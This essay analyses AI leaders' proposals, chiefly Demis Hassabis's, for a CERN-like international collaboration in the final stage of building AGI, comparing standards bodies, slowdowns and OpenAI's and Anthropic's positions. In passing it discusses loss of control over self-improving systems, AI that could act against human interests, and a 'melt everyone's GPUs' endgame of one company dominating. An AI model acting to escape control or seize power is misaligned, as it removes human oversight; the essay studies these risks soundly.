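# AI company leaders' calls for a CERN-like collaboration in the last stage of building AGI

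## What does a CERN-like final stage of AGI development mean?

Several large AI companies have declared that they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, and they are competing hard to do so. Some of their leaders, above all Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, have said that this competition should end before AGI is reached, and that scientists from many countries should take the last steps together, much as physicists do at CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva. In a CERN-like final stage, companies would develop AI separately, as they do now, until AGI is close, and then pool their work.

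Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and was chief executive of Google DeepMind until August 2026. He is now its chair and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the division, as the Free Press Journal reported in *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Hassabis was therefore running one of the competing laboratories when he made his statements up to that summer, but was no longer running it day to day when he made later ones.

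### AGI, superintelligence and the frontier

In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, and thinks it is probably a few years away. A system that lacks even one of these capabilities does not qualify. As an example of something still missing, he said in an interview published by CMSWire that nobody had yet found a good way for an AI assistant to learn about its user by changing the model itself rather than looking up stored notes.

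Journalists often use "AGI" more loosely. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) uses it for advanced systems that do a broad range of tasks faster and better than people. The best models of late 2026 arguably already meet that definition.

The disagreement matters in practice because nobody can share the last stage before AGI once AGI exists. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, had told the same CMSWire interviewer that AGI is an under-defined term. He would like everyone to agree that the world has more or less passed it and is moving towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Hassabis answered "absolutely not", and objected to turning AGI into a marketing term. If Altman is right, the stage Hassabis wants to share is over, and only the stage before superintelligence is left to discuss.

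A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. In late 2026 the leading ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta and xAI also compete with them, and DeepSeek is among the best-known Chinese developers. Hassabis counted "five or six" leaders besides his own laboratory, plus the Chinese ones, in remarks that Fortune (2026) printed in April. This small number is part of what makes talk of cooperation plausible. In his July essay, Hassabis proposes that any organisation, from any country, would count as a "Frontier Lab" if its model passed certain thresholds on a regularly updated set of tests. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

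The final stage, which Hassabis has called the "final steps", is the last period of research and training before AGI exists. Its start is hard to date before AGI has been built. One possible marker is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly help to build more capable successors with minimal human guidance. Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) that the industry had not fully reached that point in August 2026, because people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the process was starting to happen across the industry, and that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. By that marker, the final stage may have begun already, with the companies still racing.

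In this debate, a race is competition in which each developer moves faster or takes less care because others may reach AGI first. Hassabis describes the field as locked in a commercial and geopolitical race, and he worries that frontier AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it.

### CERN, and the meanings of "CERN for AI"

CERN is an intergovernmental laboratory. Twelve European states signed its founding treaty in 1953, and 25 states now run it, according to CERN's *Our Member States*. Under that treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, each state has one vote on the governing Council and pays a share of the budget based on its national income. For 2026 the shares total about 1.23 billion Swiss francs, and Germany pays a fifth of that, according to CERN's scale of contributions. Much of the budget goes into large shared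 machines such as the Large Hadron Collider, the world's most powerful particle accelerator. More than 600 institutes and universities use the facilities. CERN does no military work, and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

Not all of this carries over to AI. CERN's members are states, whereas the frontier AI developers are companies, most of them in the United States and China. Neither country is a member of CERN, though the United States has observer status for the Large Hadron Collider and China has a cooperation agreement. The founding states also limited CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", whereas AGI would have enormous commercial and military value. National physics research also continued alongside CERN, which was not formed by merging existing laboratories. Its Convention requires its laboratories to cooperate with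 those of the member states and to avoid duplicating their work.

The phrase "CERN for AI" has been used since at least 2019, with several meanings. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), five of whose nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, sorts them by technical objective. The most modest version is a shared computing facility open to any large AI research project. The comparison with CERN is almost literal here, because the machine costs more than a university can pay and many groups take turns on it. A second version is an AI safety laboratory, which would study how to understand and control AI systems and treat the findings as a public good. A third, "CERN for AI for Good", would work on things like clean energy and medicine. A fourth, "CERN for Frontier AI", is a single project that would itself train the most advanced models,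 aiming to do so safely and for broadly shared benefit.

Only the last of these would build AGI. The others could run for decades while companies went on doing that by themselves.

In practice people mix the meanings or add new ones, so a politician, a mathematician and the head of an AI company can all call for a CERN for AI and want quite different institutions. CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, a European blueprint from early 2025, proposes a single institution that would both research reliability and build cutting-edge systems. It would cost €30–35 billion over three years, which per year is roughly eight times what CERN's members pay. *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, by the mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos (2026), is about how scientists should organise themselves now that AI can do advanced mathematics. He wrote it after OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem,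 one of the most famous in the field.

The collaboration Hassabis has described is closest to the frontier project, since its scientists would take the last steps to AGI themselves. But it would begin only near the end of development, which changes the idea considerably. Sastry and colleagues envisage an institution that governments could found early and expand gradually. Each country would raise its investment as the others raised theirs, and could withhold money if it had doubts about safety. Trust would grow with the investment, partly because a country that has put a very large amount into the common project is less likely to be hiding a second one of the same size. A collaboration that began near the end would lack this history. Its members would come straight from the race, each with its own models, data centres and trade secrets, and somebody would have to decide when the final stage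 had begun.

Rival countries have worked together on big science before. Sastry and colleagues point out that CERN had cooperation agreements with the Soviet Union from 1967, that the American and Russian space agencies share the International Space Station, and that the members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, include the United States, China and Russia. ITER's membership seems to make it a closer precedent for AI than CERN, although CERN is the name people use. But none of these projects required members to give up a lead in a technology they were already selling.

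Sastry and colleagues are ambivalent about a CERN for AI. They argue that past a certain point, a private company that builds very powerful AI is making decisions for humanity as a whole, and that an international body with accountable members from every region would have a more legitimate claim to make them. But they also warn that such a body could concentrate power dangerously. It could be one of the most radical expansions of international authority in history, and in the worst case an oppressive government might gain a monopoly on the technology. There is also no widespread agreement on how to govern such a body, and starting late leaves less time to reach one.

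### Joint project, standards body and slowdown

Calls for cooperation on AGI can refer to a joint project, a standards body or an agreed slowdown, and speakers sometimes switch between these meanings without saying so. The practical way to distinguish them is by who trains the most advanced models.

In a joint project, one organisation builds the most advanced systems, either in place of the separate companies or ahead of them. The "CERN for Frontier AI" in the paper by Sastry and colleagues is an example. It would train the models and then let businesses and the public in the participating countries use them over the internet, or give copies to licensed organisations in each country. If a member state had serious worries about the next phase, the project could pause to address them. Companies would have to give up more under this arrangement than under any other, because they would no longer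 build the most advanced systems, or at least not be the first to build them.

A standards body tests models that separate companies have trained, rather than building its own. Hassabis proposed one in his July 2026 essay, and Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) carried an interview about it the same day. The United States would set up the body, and industry would provide most of the money. Companies would keep competing much as before, but they would submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first.

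Under an agreed slowdown, the companies also stay separate and keep training their own models, but they accept limits on their speed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested such a scheme in November 2026. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that under this scheme each laboratory would adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how well a model has captured the patterns in text after the first stage of training, before it is taught to solve problems and behave as an assistant. A laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. Amodei, who also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, insists that pacing does not mean halting the training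 of models.

The arrangements can overlap. Hassabis would let his standards body coordinate a slowdown among the frontier developers if the danger seemed great enough, and a joint project could slow down whenever its members wished. But they are poor substitutes for one another. A standards body could do its job perfectly, or a slowdown could hold for years, and AGI would still belong to whichever company built it first. Support for either is therefore weak evidence that a company would join a joint project.

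The comparison with CERN is therefore not enough to judge a call for the world's scientists to finish AGI together. It also matters what each company leader has explicitly proposed, whether any of it is binding, and how specific the proposal is about who would take part, when it would start and who would be in charge.

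## What has Demis Hassabis proposed, and how has it changed?

Hassabis has talked publicly about a shared final stage of AGI development since at least 2022, almost always in answer to interviewers' questions rather than in writing. He repeatedly mentions CERN, but in some answers the world's scientists come together to make AGI safe, and in others to build it. At first he described what he would advocate when the time came, but by the spring of 2026 he was describing what he wished had happened.

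### From a pause to a CERN, 2022–2024

In a DeepMind podcast episode released on 15 March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, the presenter, Hannah Fry, asked Hassabis whether the company had a responsibility to "hit pause" at any point. "Potentially," he replied. He said he had always imagined that close to AGI "the best thing to do might be to pause the pushing of the performance" of the systems (excerpts in *DeepMind*, 2022). Researchers would use the time to analyse the systems in minute detail and perhaps prove mathematically where their limits lay.

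For this he wanted people from outside the field. He said that all the world's greatest minds should be thinking about the problem, and he named the mathematician Terence Tao. He had already told Tao that the problem was more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis, a then unsolved question about prime numbers. Hassabis imagined the group as the "Avengers assembled" of the scientific world, after the film superheroes who team up against threats none of them could handle alone.

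This early version included no laboratory or member states. The outsiders would examine an unfinished system but not help finish it. It was also unclear who would pause. Fry had asked only about DeepMind, and one reader of the excerpts wondered whether Hassabis meant a worldwide pause or just one at his own company.

The same reader asked why the mathematicians should wait. Hassabis expected a "middle zone" before AGI, with signs such as a truly original idea, a new scientific theory that holds up, or an AI system that finds its own problem to solve. The reader doubted that these signs would appear early enough to leave time for a pause, and thought the work should start at once because there was so much to prove. The same objection applies to every later version of the proposal, because Hassabis has always reserved the cooperation for the last stage of building AGI.

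In November 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, Hassabis criticised others in the field for moving too hastily. He told TIME that he would "advocate not moving fast and breaking things", and compared some colleagues to experimenters who do not realise they are holding dangerous material. Perrigo (2025) recalls the conversation in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*.

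By October 2023 Hassabis was using the CERN comparison, though for a narrower purpose. He told The Guardian that he would love to see an equivalent of CERN for AI safety, which would oversee research globally, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. This is close to the AI safety laboratory in the classification by Sastry and colleagues, and companies could have supported it without giving anything up. Hassabis argued for urgency by saying that the world had taken too long to coordinate a response to climate change and must not repeat that delay with AI.

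The next version comes from another episode of the DeepMind podcast, probably recorded in 2024, since Hassabis said that Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, had existed for only a year. According to a listener's notes, *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, he still considers a "CERN for AI" the best path for the final few years of the AGI project because it would improve safety. If the notes paraphrase him accurately, the proposed joint effort had grown from studying the risks of AGI to carrying out the last years of the project itself.

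According to the notes, Hassabis wanted countries to cooperate to build AGI on provably safe architectures, meaning basic designs shown to be safe. Different countries and people would then have their own systems rather than share a single AGI. On this account, the joint stage is temporary, and its main product is a design that others can copy. Governments would have to commit to less than if they shared one machine permanently. But the plan depends on a proof of safety that nobody had, and Hassabis conceded in the same episode that nobody yet knew how to contain an AGI.

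He also argued that open science is almost always good, but made an exception for technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses, including AGI, because developers must keep them from people and nations that would misuse them. CERN, however, has to make its results generally available. A CERN for AGI on his terms would have to keep some results secret, and someone would have to decide which countries could see them.

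### The idea in 2025

In February 2025 Hassabis attended the AI Action Summit in Paris, where the United States and Britain refused to sign a joint statement that critics had already faulted for lacking enforceable commitments. He told Axios that cooperation on international rules for AI "seems to be very difficult for the world to do". He cited climate change, which he had used in 2023 to illustrate the danger of delay, as evidence that countries might not manage to cooperate at all.

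He had no specific plan for overcoming this. But he said AI was "too important for it only to be one set of people" working on it, so governments, companies, academics and civil society would all have to be involved. This was already a much wider group than the mathematicians of 2022.

The most elaborate version of the idea also dates from 2025. Hassabis proposed a "CERN for AGI" alongside a governing body like the United Nations and a monitor like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

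These additions address the risk that someone outside the project is secretly building AGI. CERN has never faced a comparable risk, because it would lose little more than prestige if another laboratory found a particle first. The members of an AGI project would need inspectors to look for secret projects, and some authority to decide what to do about them. The additions make the design more complete than a research collaboration alone, but also much harder to set up. A few willing countries could found a laboratory, while inspections achieve little unless the countries that most need inspecting agree to them.

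In an interview that TIME published on 27 April 2025, Hassabis said he thought the field was on the cusp of "the final steps of AGI", and that international standards and cooperation, "not just between countries, but also between companies and researchers", kept him up at night. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis had obtained a pledge that the company's AI would never serve military purposes. Google has since dropped the pledge and sells DeepMind's technology to armed forces. In the interview, Hassabis denied having compromised and defended the change partly by saying that the world had become much more dangerous. He thus gave worsening relations between countries as a reason to work with Western militaries. This is compatible with wanting international cooperation, but it makes cooperation harder to achieve, because a rival country has less reason to trust a laboratory that supplies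 the American military.

On 2 June he spoke at the South by Southwest festival in London. He argued that nothing would be meaningful without some international cooperation, because many countries research AI, build data centres or host the systems, but "unfortunately that's looking quite difficult in today's geopolitical context". *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation 'difficult'* (2025), an Agence France-Presse report published by ABS-CBN, says he also called for "smart, adaptable regulation", a more modest request that a single government can meet.

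### January 2026: a pause if everyone joins

The best-known statement comes from an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg in Davos on 20 January 2026, during the World Economic Forum. Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he said (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

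Hassabis then went beyond the question, saying it had always been his dream that researchers would collaborate scientifically as the "threshold moment" of AGI came near. He said he sometimes talked about "setting up an international CERN equivalent for AI", where the best minds in the world would "do the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way".

Chang had asked about a slowdown, and Hassabis answered by proposing a joint project. A company could agree to pause for a year without agreeing to hand over its models afterward. People quote the exchange as support for a pause, and the first three words of his answer do support one, but most of the rest is about the joint project.

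Hassabis also widened the membership, or at least brought together two groups he had once mentioned separately. In the 2022 podcast, he wanted philosophers, sociologists and psychologists to help define an AI system's values while mathematicians worked out its limits. In Davos, he said philosophers, social scientists and economists should join technologists in the final stage itself, to work out "what we want from this technology" and how to use it to benefit all humanity.

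This makes the final stage harder to finish, because philosophers and economists from every part of the world may never agree on what AI is for, whereas a mathematical proof is either complete or not. Hassabis did not explain whether the philosophers and economists would have to agree before the scientists could proceed, or would only advise them.

Hassabis told Chang that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", then immediately added "at least on some kind of minimum standards". A worldwide pause would require every country with a serious AI programme to stop, while minimum standards might require only common safety tests before release, which companies could pass without slowing down. He did not say which would be enough, only that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment" and would have to improve.

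AI safety advocates applauded Hassabis online, but the journalist Robert Wright wrote in his newsletter three days later that the answer was "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expected all the competitors to agree soon. This is a fair criticism of the first part of the answer, because Chang's question had already removed the main obstacle and Hassabis risked nothing by saying yes. It applies less well to the CERN idea, which Hassabis had been bringing up for years and which Chang had not asked about. Repeating the idea shows that he probably means it, though not that he would accept the sacrifices it would require.

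Until countries cooperate more, Hassabis relies on much smaller-scale cooperation between laboratories. In the same interview, he said he was on good terms with nearly all the leaders of the other top laboratories and cited close work with Anthropic on safety and security protocols, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026).

He was more cautious on a panel at the forum with a competitor, Amodei. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* dates the panel to the same day. In the transcript published by Gee (2026) in *Letters #314/315*, Hassabis calls for international understanding on things like minimum safety standards for deployment. He said "a slightly slower pace" might also be good, so that society could get this right, but it "would require some coordination". He did not mention CERN in that answer. The moderator then did, describing a CERN-like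 organisation as "a million years from where we are in the real world".

### Spring 2026: the ideal world

A few weeks later Hassabis gave his longest account of the idea to Cleo Abram, who makes the interview series *Huge Conversations*. The recording dates from about March 2026, since he said that DeepMind's March 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol was almost exactly ten years earlier. Versolexis' *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved with Google DeepMind CEO* is a full transcript.

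Abram reminded Hassabis that he had told The Guardian that, if he had had his way, he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and "maybe cured cancer or something like that". After ChatGPT came out, Hassabis ended up running all of Google's AI, including its consumer products. Abram asked what the world had gained and lost by the change.

Hassabis answered that it "would have been great" to approach "the latter stages of building it, which we're in now" carefully and rigorously, using the scientific method. In his ideal world, the best scientists would be collaborating in a CERN-like effort and making sure they understood each step on the way to AGI. This might take "a decade or even two decades longer", but he thought it would make sense given the enormity of the technology.

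He thus made clear how much delay the idea would involve. Even the shorter of these delays is about as long as the period between DeepMind's Go victory and the interview, far longer than the few months that the word "pause" might suggest. Any company or country that accepted the delay would need to be very sure that the others were accepting it too.

He also argued that such a delay would not have kept people from all the benefits of AI, because narrow systems, which do only one thing, could have provided many of them. His example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which he says more than three million scientists use. In his view, developers could have built many more such tools while working slowly on AGI, and these might have led to new medicines, materials or sources of energy.

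This is the strongest part of his case, but AlphaFold does not yet prove it. Abram had struggled to find a drug that patients could take thanks to AlphaFold. Hassabis replied that most of the work was still basic biology, though some drugs were in clinical trials, and that he hoped to see dozens in a few years. Narrow AI has transformed a field of research, but it is uncertain whether cures could have come quickly enough to make the world patient about AGI.

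Hassabis blamed the failure of his plan mainly on how the technology developed. He and his colleagues had expected to need one to three more breakthroughs before AI could handle language and abstract concepts. Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, turned out to be nearly enough, with some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) added. OpenAI scaled this up and released ChatGPT, which went viral to everyone's surprise. This led to a "ferocious commercial pressure race", in addition to competition between the United States and China.

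He then listed the advantages of what had happened instead. Progress was much faster, the public could use AI only three to six months behind the versions in the laboratories, and society could get used to it gradually. He also said that however good developers' own testing is, they cannot fully understand their systems until "they're stress-tested by millions of people".

That last point complicates the CERN idea, which is meant to let scientists understand each step before they take the next. If understanding requires millions of users, a closed collaboration could not achieve it by careful research alone. It would have to release its systems to the public as it went, much as the companies do now, though without the pressure to be first. Hassabis did not try to reconcile the two arguments.

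His remark that the latter stages had begun also fits poorly with the warning signs he gave for them in 2022, which included a new scientific theory that holds up and an AI system coming up with its own problem. At the Davos panel, weeks before the Abram interview, he still listed finding the right question or forming a hypothesis among the abilities AI lacked. By his own account, then, the last stage began before some of its warning signs had appeared, as the sceptical reader of 2022 had feared.

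"We're not in that world," he told Abram, and described himself as a scientist first but also "a pragmatic engineer" who has to deal with the world as he finds it. He still asked for international cooperation on safety among the leading laboratories, academics and the government-run AI safety institutes that test advanced models. Under such cooperation, each company would still build its own AGI.

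Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, appeared at about the same time and draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him. Hassabis told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026). The Wire's review, *No, the People Who Are Building AI Don't Know*, lists the CERN-like body among the failed attempts at governance that the book documents, along with OpenAI's non-profit board and the AI summit at Bletchley Park. Mallaby writes that after ChatGPT, however much Hassabis might have wished to slow progress toward AGI, "he saw no choice but to rush forward", in a passage quoted in *The Infinity Man*. The newsletter finds this explanation plausible, if perhaps also convenient.

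### Since the spring of 2026

At an event in London with Mallaby in April, Hassabis said he had a "gnawing feeling" that getting AGI "safely over the line for humanity" mattered much more than the commercial race (Ahmed, 2026, *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*). He said there needed to be more international cooperation and coordination on safety and on the balance of benefits and risks, although that was "very hard with geopolitics as it is today".

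His proposals then gave the United States a larger role. In a conversation at Stanford that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published in June, he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories and called for regulation "fleet-footed" enough to keep up with them. He and Amodei also called for a US-led coalition at the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*. In July he published an essay proposing a standards body answerable to the US government, as Axios reported. That body resembles the atomic-energy-style monitor he proposed in 2025 more than it resembles CERN, since it would check other people's work, but a single country would set it up.

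Neither Hassabis nor Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him and is its chief AGI scientist, appears to have repeated the call for a CERN-like final stage since Hassabis changed jobs in August. They had a natural opportunity in September, when they launched the DeepMind Institute with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes the institute as a forum where Google, DeepMind and outside researchers work on the biggest questions about AGI.

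The institute's launch essay describes a situation much like the one for which Hassabis once wanted the world's best minds. Today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, but the three directors expect those gaps to close soon, and they warn of a possible "loss of control in future self-improving systems". Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, adds that contributors' essays do not represent Google's official view. The institute brings in people from outside the company, as Hassabis wanted in 2022, but they come to publish and debate, while Google and its competitors build the systems.

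At the launch, Legg told the Financial Times that AI's capabilities must not advance faster than the controls on it, and that Amodei's call to slow, but not pause, the release of frontier models was "interesting directionally" and "worth considering". That is mild support for a slowdown among separate companies. Legg also thought it premature to declare that AGI had arrived, so for him, as for Hassabis, companies could still collaborate on the last stage of building it.

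### What stayed constant and what moved

Hassabis's basic proposal has stayed the same for more than four years. He thinks developers should replace haste with scientific care in the last stage of building AGI, and that the people doing this work should come from far beyond one company. At least since he began comparing the effort to CERN, he has not presented it as something DeepMind could do alone.

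The collaboration's purpose has expanded. In 2022, the scientists were to find the limits of a system that somebody else had built. Later they were to take the last steps to AGI themselves, and in January 2026 they were also to help decide what humanity wants from it. The inspectors and UN-like body that Hassabis proposed alongside the collaboration in 2025 are missing from both of his main statements in 2026. When he returned to the idea of a monitor in July, it was an American one. In Paris he had told Axios that any arrangement had to be international, because otherwise nations would compete. An American-led arrangement could still become international, since other countries might join later, but it would not start as a laboratory that belongs to all its members.

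Hassabis's forecasts help explain why his plan turned into a regret. In the 2022 podcast he would not have been surprised by AGI "in the next decade or two". By April 2025 he thought it was maybe five to ten years away, and in January 2026 he put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50 per cent. In October 2026 he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine that it could arrive by 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026). Adding the extra decade or two that he considers sensible would put AGI between 2038 and 2049. In 2022 there might have been ten or twenty years to found an institution for the final stage, but his latest estimate leaves two or three, and the institution he has described would take longer than that to build.

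## Have the heads of other AI companies proposed the same thing?

Neither OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nor Dario Amodei of Anthropic has adopted Hassabis's plan for the final stage of building AGI. OpenAI's leaders did suggest a joint project in writing in May 2023, five months before Hassabis told The Guardian that he would love to see a CERN for AI safety, but it was one of two options they named. Altman now prefers an international inspection agency. Amodei wants democratic countries to keep a lead in AI while their companies continue to build it separately.

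### OpenAI's two options in 2023

Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, signed OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post about AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought AI could conceivably exceed the skill of experts in most fields within ten years and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of 2023.

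They believed such systems might threaten humanity's existence, so they wanted the leading developers to coordinate, and they suggested two ways to do it. Major governments could set up a project that "many current efforts become part of", or the developers could agree to limit how much the most advanced AI improves each year, with a new international organisation backing the agreement.

The government-led project comes close to what Hassabis has described, but whole organisations would join it, whereas Hassabis usually talks about individual scientists. It was also meant to manage superintelligence, which comes after AGI, so the companies could in principle have raced to AGI and joined forces only afterwards. Altman and his co-authors did not say when the project should start, who would run it or what would happen to developers that stayed out.

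They did not choose between the options either, although the first would end OpenAI's independence and the second would only require it to improve more slowly. OpenAI has since returned to a version of the second option. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want laboratories to agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards required before each step up.

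The three also proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would have authority over any developer whose capability or resources, such as computing power, exceeded a certain threshold. It could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they released a model. Before the agency existed, companies could start following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then adopt them. Developers below the threshold, including open-source projects, would need no licences or audits. The agency would concentrate on existential risk and leave each country to decide matters such as what an AI system may say.

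OpenAI's leaders also wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits of AI, though they admitted they did not yet know how to arrange this. Their post therefore largely resembles Hassabis's 2025 scheme, which combined a CERN with a nuclear-style monitor and a body like the United Nations. But they were more confident about an inspection agency than about a joint project. They wrote that the world was "likely" to need the agency eventually, but only that governments "could" set up the project.

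Their reasons for not stopping the development of superintelligence also point to a difficulty with the project. They argued that the benefits were too tempting, that the cost of building it was falling every year, and that more and more organisations were trying. Stopping them all would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. A project that only "many" developers joined would face the same problem, because the others could carry on outside it. As a partial answer, they suggested tracking computing power and energy use, which could reveal a large secret effort. This works best while building the most advanced AI takes enormous data centres, so their point about falling costs suggests that tracking would become less reliable over time.

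### Altman's three endgames

In October 2026 Altman took up the subject again at an internal meeting with OpenAI's staff. The Information reported on the talk a few days later in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, and several other outlets have summarised that report. The fullest summary is Long Yue's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, written for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, adds some history and notes that the talk was not an official statement of OpenAI's strategy. These accounts of the talk all rely on two people familiar with the meeting, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

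Altman told employees about three paths that people in the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, and said OpenAI would have to decide within a year which one to promote. He favours an international body like the IAEA to enforce safety standards, much as he did in 2023. Every country that develops frontier models would have to cooperate, but companies would still build the models, so this would not be a joint project.

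The "Demis plan", as Altman called it, would be one such proposal. Under it, the main AI companies would merge, or channel their work through a single institution modelled on CERN, which would supply new models to the participating countries. The plan closely resembles the "CERN for Frontier AI" that Sastry and colleagues described in 2024, including in how member countries would get access to the results.

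The name only partly fits what Hassabis has proposed. Long traces the plan to an idea Hassabis put forward about ten years ago, but in Davos Hassabis left open what would happen to the scientists' employers, which Altman's version makes explicit. Huxiu also notes that the merger goes much further than Hassabis's latest formal proposal, the standards body of July 2026, and that neither Google nor Anthropic has agreed to merge with anyone.

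Huxiu asks whether OpenAI would accept an institution led by Google, or Google one led by OpenAI. Each company's models, data, investors and government contracts are tied to its own business, which makes merging them much harder than getting several universities to do research together. The companies might also compete for control of the new institution. A merger could still help with safety, because the rivals would no longer be rushing to release the next model before each other and could put more of their resources into safety research.

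In the third endgame, the "Eliezer plan", one company is the first to build AI that can improve itself. It uses the resulting wealth to deprive every other developer of computing power, which Altman described as "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. He included this endgame only for completeness. "Obviously I think that one's terrible," he said, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026).

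Altman named this plan after Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer who in 2022 gave burning all GPUs as an extreme example of what it might take to stop others from building dangerous AI. Huxiu notes that Yudkowsky said at the time he was not recommending it. Yudkowsky has ties to some of Anthropic's leading figures, and some OpenAI employees took the name as a veiled criticism of Anthropic.

Altman rejected the takeover by one company, but none of these accounts reports him rejecting the merger, so it remains a possibility for OpenAI, at least in principle. But he said that both the agency and the merger would need large-scale coordination between companies or governments, and that OpenAI could not let its competitors gain an advantage in the meantime. If the company takes the full year to decide, it will choose in about October 2027. If OpenAI began to promote a merger then, and Hassabis's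 latest forecast for AGI is right, there might be only months to arrange it before the last stage of building AGI was over.

Altman may also object to a merger on principle. On 29 October he appeared on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison, in an episode titled *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*. Someone who opposes a single superintelligence because it concentrates too much power would have reason to distrust a merged laboratory as well as a dominant company. A laboratory owned by many countries would be more accountable, but it might still produce only one system.

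### Amodei and the democratic lead

Amodei's doubts about worldwide cooperation mostly concern China. At the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in March 2025, he said he supported the talks on AI that the Biden administration had started with Beijing but was "not especially optimistic" (transcript of *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He could imagine laws that restrained companies in the United States and allied democracies. But he found it hard to imagine either of two rival powers slowing down much, because the technology might have more economic and military value than everything else put together.

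Amodei did think the two countries might agree on something narrow, as rivals have done on nuclear safety, because both had reason to fear AI that acted on its own against human interests. He said this danger was still speculative, but that strong evidence that it was imminent might make more collaboration possible. Even then, he did not expect the two countries to stop competing. Hassabis also expects cooperation to come late, but he ties it to the approach of AGI rather than to evidence of danger.

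Amodei's next major statement was *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay published on 26 January 2026, six days after Hassabis's Davos interview (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In it, he called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company did not build it, others would do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, he wrote, authoritarian countries would keep going, and nobody had a means of enforcement that could persuade them to stop.

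This is close to Hassabis's remark that a pause is no use unless the whole world agrees. Hassabis hoped for wider agreement, but Amodei looked for a plan that did not need China's consent. Under his plan, democracies would refuse to sell China advanced chips or the machines that make them. He thought China was several years behind in producing such chips in quantity, and that companies would probably build AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within that time. Democracies could use this lead as a "buffer" to build AI more carefully and still finish first. They would manage the race among their own companies through laws and industry standards.

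Amodei tries to use the buffer to reconcile taking time over safety with staying ahead of autocracies, two aims that he admits are in tension. But without binding rules, companies in the leading countries could spend the extra time competing with each other instead of on safety. Amodei wanted such rules, but he acknowledged that American policymakers had largely rejected even the chip controls and modest regulation that Anthropic had asked for.

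He also feared that recursive self-improvement would let the leading country pull so far ahead that it would be hard to catch. This makes a lead for democracies more urgent in his eyes. It also makes sharing the final stage with China look much more dangerous, because if self-improvement begins with the last steps towards AGI, scientists who took part could go home knowing how to start it.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark attacked the strategy, which Amodei had earlier called the "entente". He argued that it was fundamentally flawed and would harm American national security whatever one's politics. Their disagreement matters to the case for a joint final stage. Finishing first makes sense if the greatest danger is that a hostile government controls AGI. But it offers no protection if the greatest danger is that nobody can control AGI, in which case the United States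 and China would both gain from a shared and slower approach. Amodei takes both dangers seriously, so much of his plan depends on whether the lead is long enough and whether companies would use it to slow down.

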